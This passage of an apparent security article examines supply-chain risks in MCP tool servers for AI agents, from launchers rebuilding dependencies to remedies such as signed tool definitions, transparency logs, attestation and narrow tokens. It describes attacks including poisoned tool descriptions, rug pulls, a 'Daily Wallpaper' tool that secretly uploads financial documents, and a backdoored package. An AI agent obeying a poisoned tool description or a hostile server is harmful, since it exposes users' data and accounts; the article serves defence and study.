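The cause was the launcher, uvx, which downloads a Python package and runs it. The project behind one community server had published a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency. uvx ignored the lock file and fetched the current versions each time it rebuilt the server's environment. One server started 162 times in a week. Most starts reused an existing environment, but uvx had still built 19 environments for the same release, about one every two days.

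Zorz doesn't report any malicious code in these updates, but a hijacked library could be installed even if it is available for only minutes or hours before somebody removes it. If a launcher rebuilds every 44 hours and a malicious version is online for one hour, the chance of installing it is about 2%. Among 1,000 workstations that rebuild this often, about 20 would install it. The servers in Corelight's lab also had a lot of access, making more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

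Corelight then reviewed 35 tool servers from two vendors' catalogs and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation could pull in new dependencies at every start, or at every install or build. This wasn't a random sample, so the share among all servers could be quite different.

Corelight froze the code of five servers by installing them once from lock files with hashes, starting them directly and turning off update checks. This worked: over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and the installed packages matched the first day's list every time.

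The drawback is that frozen code gets old. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, including some that were important for security. Someone therefore has to check the frozen packages for vulnerabilities and update them. James Lagermann, who ran the study, every night checks the servers he maintains.

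The user of a remote server can't repeat any of this. The packages are on Example Weather's machines, and customers can't list them through the protocol. Example Weather could publish a list, but customers would have to trust that it matched the running program. Even a careful operator may know little about its own suppliers, such as a hosting company with a flaw like Smithery's.

### What each remedy can prove

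Several proposals would give customers better evidence about a server or reduce what a hostile one can do:

| Measure | What it can prove | State of adoption in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed tool definitions | Someone with the publisher's key approved this text | Proposals and prototypes |
| Registry that versions tool definitions | What the publisher declared, and when | Missing from the official registry |
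| Public log of changes | The text is on a record that others can inspect | Proposals |
| Attested server code | Which program the machine started | Hardware is on sale, but no accepted MCP proposal covers it |
| Narrow tokens and less data | Nothing about the change, but they limit the damage | Tokens for one server are in the protocol; data limits are mostly research |

None of these measures proves that a change is harmless, so someone still has to examine the new text or code at every update. The security company Bishop Fox recommends reviewing community packages again before each update, because postmark-mcp had a clean history until its owner added the backdoor.

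### Signed tool definitions

The best-known signing proposal is the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, designed to stop rug pulls and impostors (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025, *ETDI*). A publisher creates a cryptographic key pair, keeps the private key secret and gives clients the public key. The publisher then signs each complete tool definition, including its version number and the permissions it needs.

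The client checks the signature and compares the definition with the one the user approved. If the content has changed but the version number hasn't, the client reports tampering and asks the user to approve the definition again. It also asks for approval again when the version number goes up. If the version is older, the client allows it, warns the user or blocks it, depending on its policy.

Signing improves on pinning most when an intruder controls the hosting account but doesn't have the private key, because they can't issue a new definition that passes the check. This protection disappears if the operator stores the key on the same server, as might happen when software signs each release automatically.

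Signing doesn't stop the owner from poisoning a tool's description, because the owner can sign the poisoned version too. It doesn't reliably detect new code either. Bhatt and colleagues propose adding a hash of the tool's API contract, which describes the requests its underlying service accepts and the replies it returns. The hash would change if the contract changed, but code can start copying data without changing the contract.

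In the paper's example, a tool called "Daily Wallpaper" stays at version 1.0 while its owner changes the code to search the user's documents for financial information and upload them. ETDI requires a new version for any change in function, but a dishonest owner can ignore that rule. If the definition and contract stay the same, the old signature is still valid. ETDI would help only if something else also blocked the tool from files outside its approved permissions.

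Bhatt and colleagues list several drawbacks: publishers have to protect their keys, clients need new code, each check takes time, and users have to deal with more approval requests. The scheme also needs many publishers and clients to adopt it, since a client that rejected every unsigned tool today would reject nearly all of them.

A simpler proposal, SEP-1766, would require servers to publish a hash of every tool definition. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), which describes a gateway project's decision to implement the idea early. By late October it was not on the Model Context Protocol project's list of accepted and final proposals. That list has several entries on authorization, but none with signatures, hashes, attestation or logs of changes in the title.

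*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing every message as well as the tool definitions. A hijacker without the key couldn't forge a reply, but could still forward requests to the real server and copy the traffic. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops many of the internet's standards. The current version expires in February 2027. The first version had no area director responsible for guiding it through the standards process.

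### Registries that record tool definitions

*Same Name, Different Server* recommends that the official registry store each version of a server's tool definitions, require fresh consent when an endpoint moves to another host, and publish the differences between versions in machine-readable form.

The stored definitions would let new users see how a server's tools had changed. Someone about to approve the weather server could find out that `get_forecast` had gained a suspicious input last week, even though their own client had never fetched the older list. But the registry would store only what the publisher submitted, so a client would still have to compare that record with the live tool list. Servers that give different customers different lists would need several records.

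Fresh consent for a new host would be needed fairly rarely, because only 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one registry version had made such a move. It would cover a stolen registry account, but not a hijack of the original hostname.

Docker already does something similar for the code in its own catalog of tool servers. It ties each server to an exact commit, a saved state of the source code. Each proposed update gets a separate review, in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex look for risky or malicious changes and a person makes the final decision. Unlike a signature, this review is meant to establish whether an update is harmless. It works because Docker has the code. With a hosted server, Docker's reviewers would face the same problem as any other outsider, since the operator could run different code from what they reviewed.

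### Public logs of changes

A public log could partly address attacks on selected victims. Sohail suggests one modelled on Certificate Transparency, the system of public certificate logs. Operators would submit each version of their tool definitions, and clients would check that the list they received was in the log. An operator who wanted to send a poisoned description to one company would then have to publish it in a log that anyone could search.

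Such logs are hard to alter because each entry is hashed, the hashes are joined in pairs and hashed again, and this repeats until a single hash represents the whole log. Proving that an entry is included requires only the hashes along the path from that entry to the final hash. Doubling the size of the log adds one step to this path. According to research cited in *Right to History* (2026), a log of 80 million events needs a proof of 3 kB. A second kind of proof confirms that a newer log still contains everything in the older one.

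Clients and monitors also have to compare the final hashes they receive, or a dishonest log could keep two versions undetected. The proxy that Ameur and colleagues built keeps a signed log of its own decisions and can detect later tampering with that log. But because the log is private, the proxy can't detect when another client receives a different tool list.

A log would also help with servers that require a login, which outside scanners usually can't inspect. But some companies won't want to publish the tools they offer to particular customers. If they publish only hashes, outsiders can tell that a definition changed but can't read the definition. Somebody also has to watch the log, and a poisoned definition may do its damage before anyone notices it. Sohail presents the idea as a direction for future design and doesn't offer a tested system.

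### Attested server code

Remote attestation is the only measure here that directly addresses new code behind the same address. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor isolates even from the machine's own operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the general method, which would work roughly like this for the weather server:

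1. The client sends the server a random number, so that the server can't reuse an old answer.
2. The processor supplies a hash of the code and configuration that it loaded at the start.
3. The processor signs the hash together with the random number, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The client checks the signature and the number, and compares the hash with the one for an approved program.

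If all of these checks pass, the client has good evidence of which program the machine started. The client should also tie the proof to its encrypted connection. Otherwise, a hijacker could pass the random number to the real server and return the server's valid answer.

The evidence depends on the processor's security, on trust in its manufacturer, and on someone having approved the right program. A reviewer would have to read Example Weather's source code, build it and get the same hash. Every update, including updates to libraries, would need a new approval. If Example Weather changed its dependencies every two days, as Corelight's launcher did, reviewers would struggle to keep up.

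Attestation also describes how a program started, so it may miss an intruder who later exploits a flaw in it. It doesn't cover outside data sources. And a program written to store every customer's location would pass, since it would be running as approved.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses "attestation" for something weaker, in which the server signs a record containing hashes of its tool definitions and dependencies. Without special hardware, the record proves only what the operator claims to be running.

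Cloud companies already sell the hardware needed for attestation as "confidential computing", according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). Omega, a research system described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), attests an agent's code, models and supporting software, and saves time by measuring only the components it has not already measured. For most tool servers, the harder part would be persuading operators to publish code that outsiders can review.

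### Narrow tokens and less data

Customers can limit the damage from a hostile server even if they don't detect it. Microsoft's guidance on supply-chain attacks, *MCP04*, states that no single control prevents them and recommends reducing the "blast radius", meaning how much an attacker can reach after getting in.

Limiting the access token is a good first step. A calendar server that only needs to read appointments should have a token that can't delete them, covers one calendar and expires soon. Tokens limited to single projects would have exposed much less at Mittwald.

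Limiting the agent's tools can stop a misled model but not a hostile server operator. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* describes a client that connects to Google's Gmail server and can use only a fixed list of tools, such as searching for messages and creating drafts. If the model tries to call a tool named `delete_everything`, the client refuses before sending anything. But if the token allows deletion, a hostile operator can use it to delete messages directly, without the model calling a tool. The paper acknowledges that its design doesn't stop an approved server from misbehaving within the tools it has been granted.

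Some servers also pass the user's token to another service. The census found code for this in 98 of the 14,353 servers it scanned, and a manual check suggested that about four-fifths of such findings were real. When the server is remote, its operator's machine holds a token that works elsewhere, so a stolen copy could do damage well beyond that server.

Sending less data in each call limits what a compromised server can copy. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* describes software that labels each piece of data with its source server and sensitivity, then blocks any call that would send data to a server without the necessary clearance. Text from a private email, for example, couldn't end up in a request to the weather server. Someone has to set these labels and clearances, and data is hard to track once the model has paraphrased it.

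When requesting a forecast, the client could round the user's coordinates to one decimal place. This moves the north–south position by at most about 6 km, which rarely matters for tomorrow's rain but hides the user's street. A server that collects a series of rounded locations could still work out where the user travels. Shen and colleagues use the term "privacy inversion" for combining harmless pieces of data to infer something private.

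Aun and colleagues use a stricter method for tools that users run themselves. They start each call in a fresh copy of the tool, which has never held user data, and give it only the data that the destination may receive. If a call involves destinations with different permissions, each destination gets a separate copy. Hidden code can still run, but it has no forbidden data to leak.

The researchers detected no leaks in 153 attack runs with this method, compared with leaks in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs under the weaker defences they tested. Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The guarantee depends on correct labels and secure isolation, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing. A customer can't make a remote operator discard its memory between calls, so only the client's limits on outgoing data apply to a remote server.

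Narrower access also means that fewer doubtful alarms interrupt people's work. In the earlier email server example, if a narrower token cut the possible loss from $50,000 to $5,000, the threshold for pausing the server would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

A customer can reduce access only so far, because a server that summarises an inbox has to read it. The customer can exclude confidential folders, or run the server locally with frozen dependencies and accept the work of updating it. If neither is practical, the only way to keep the messages from a hostile operator is not to connect the server.
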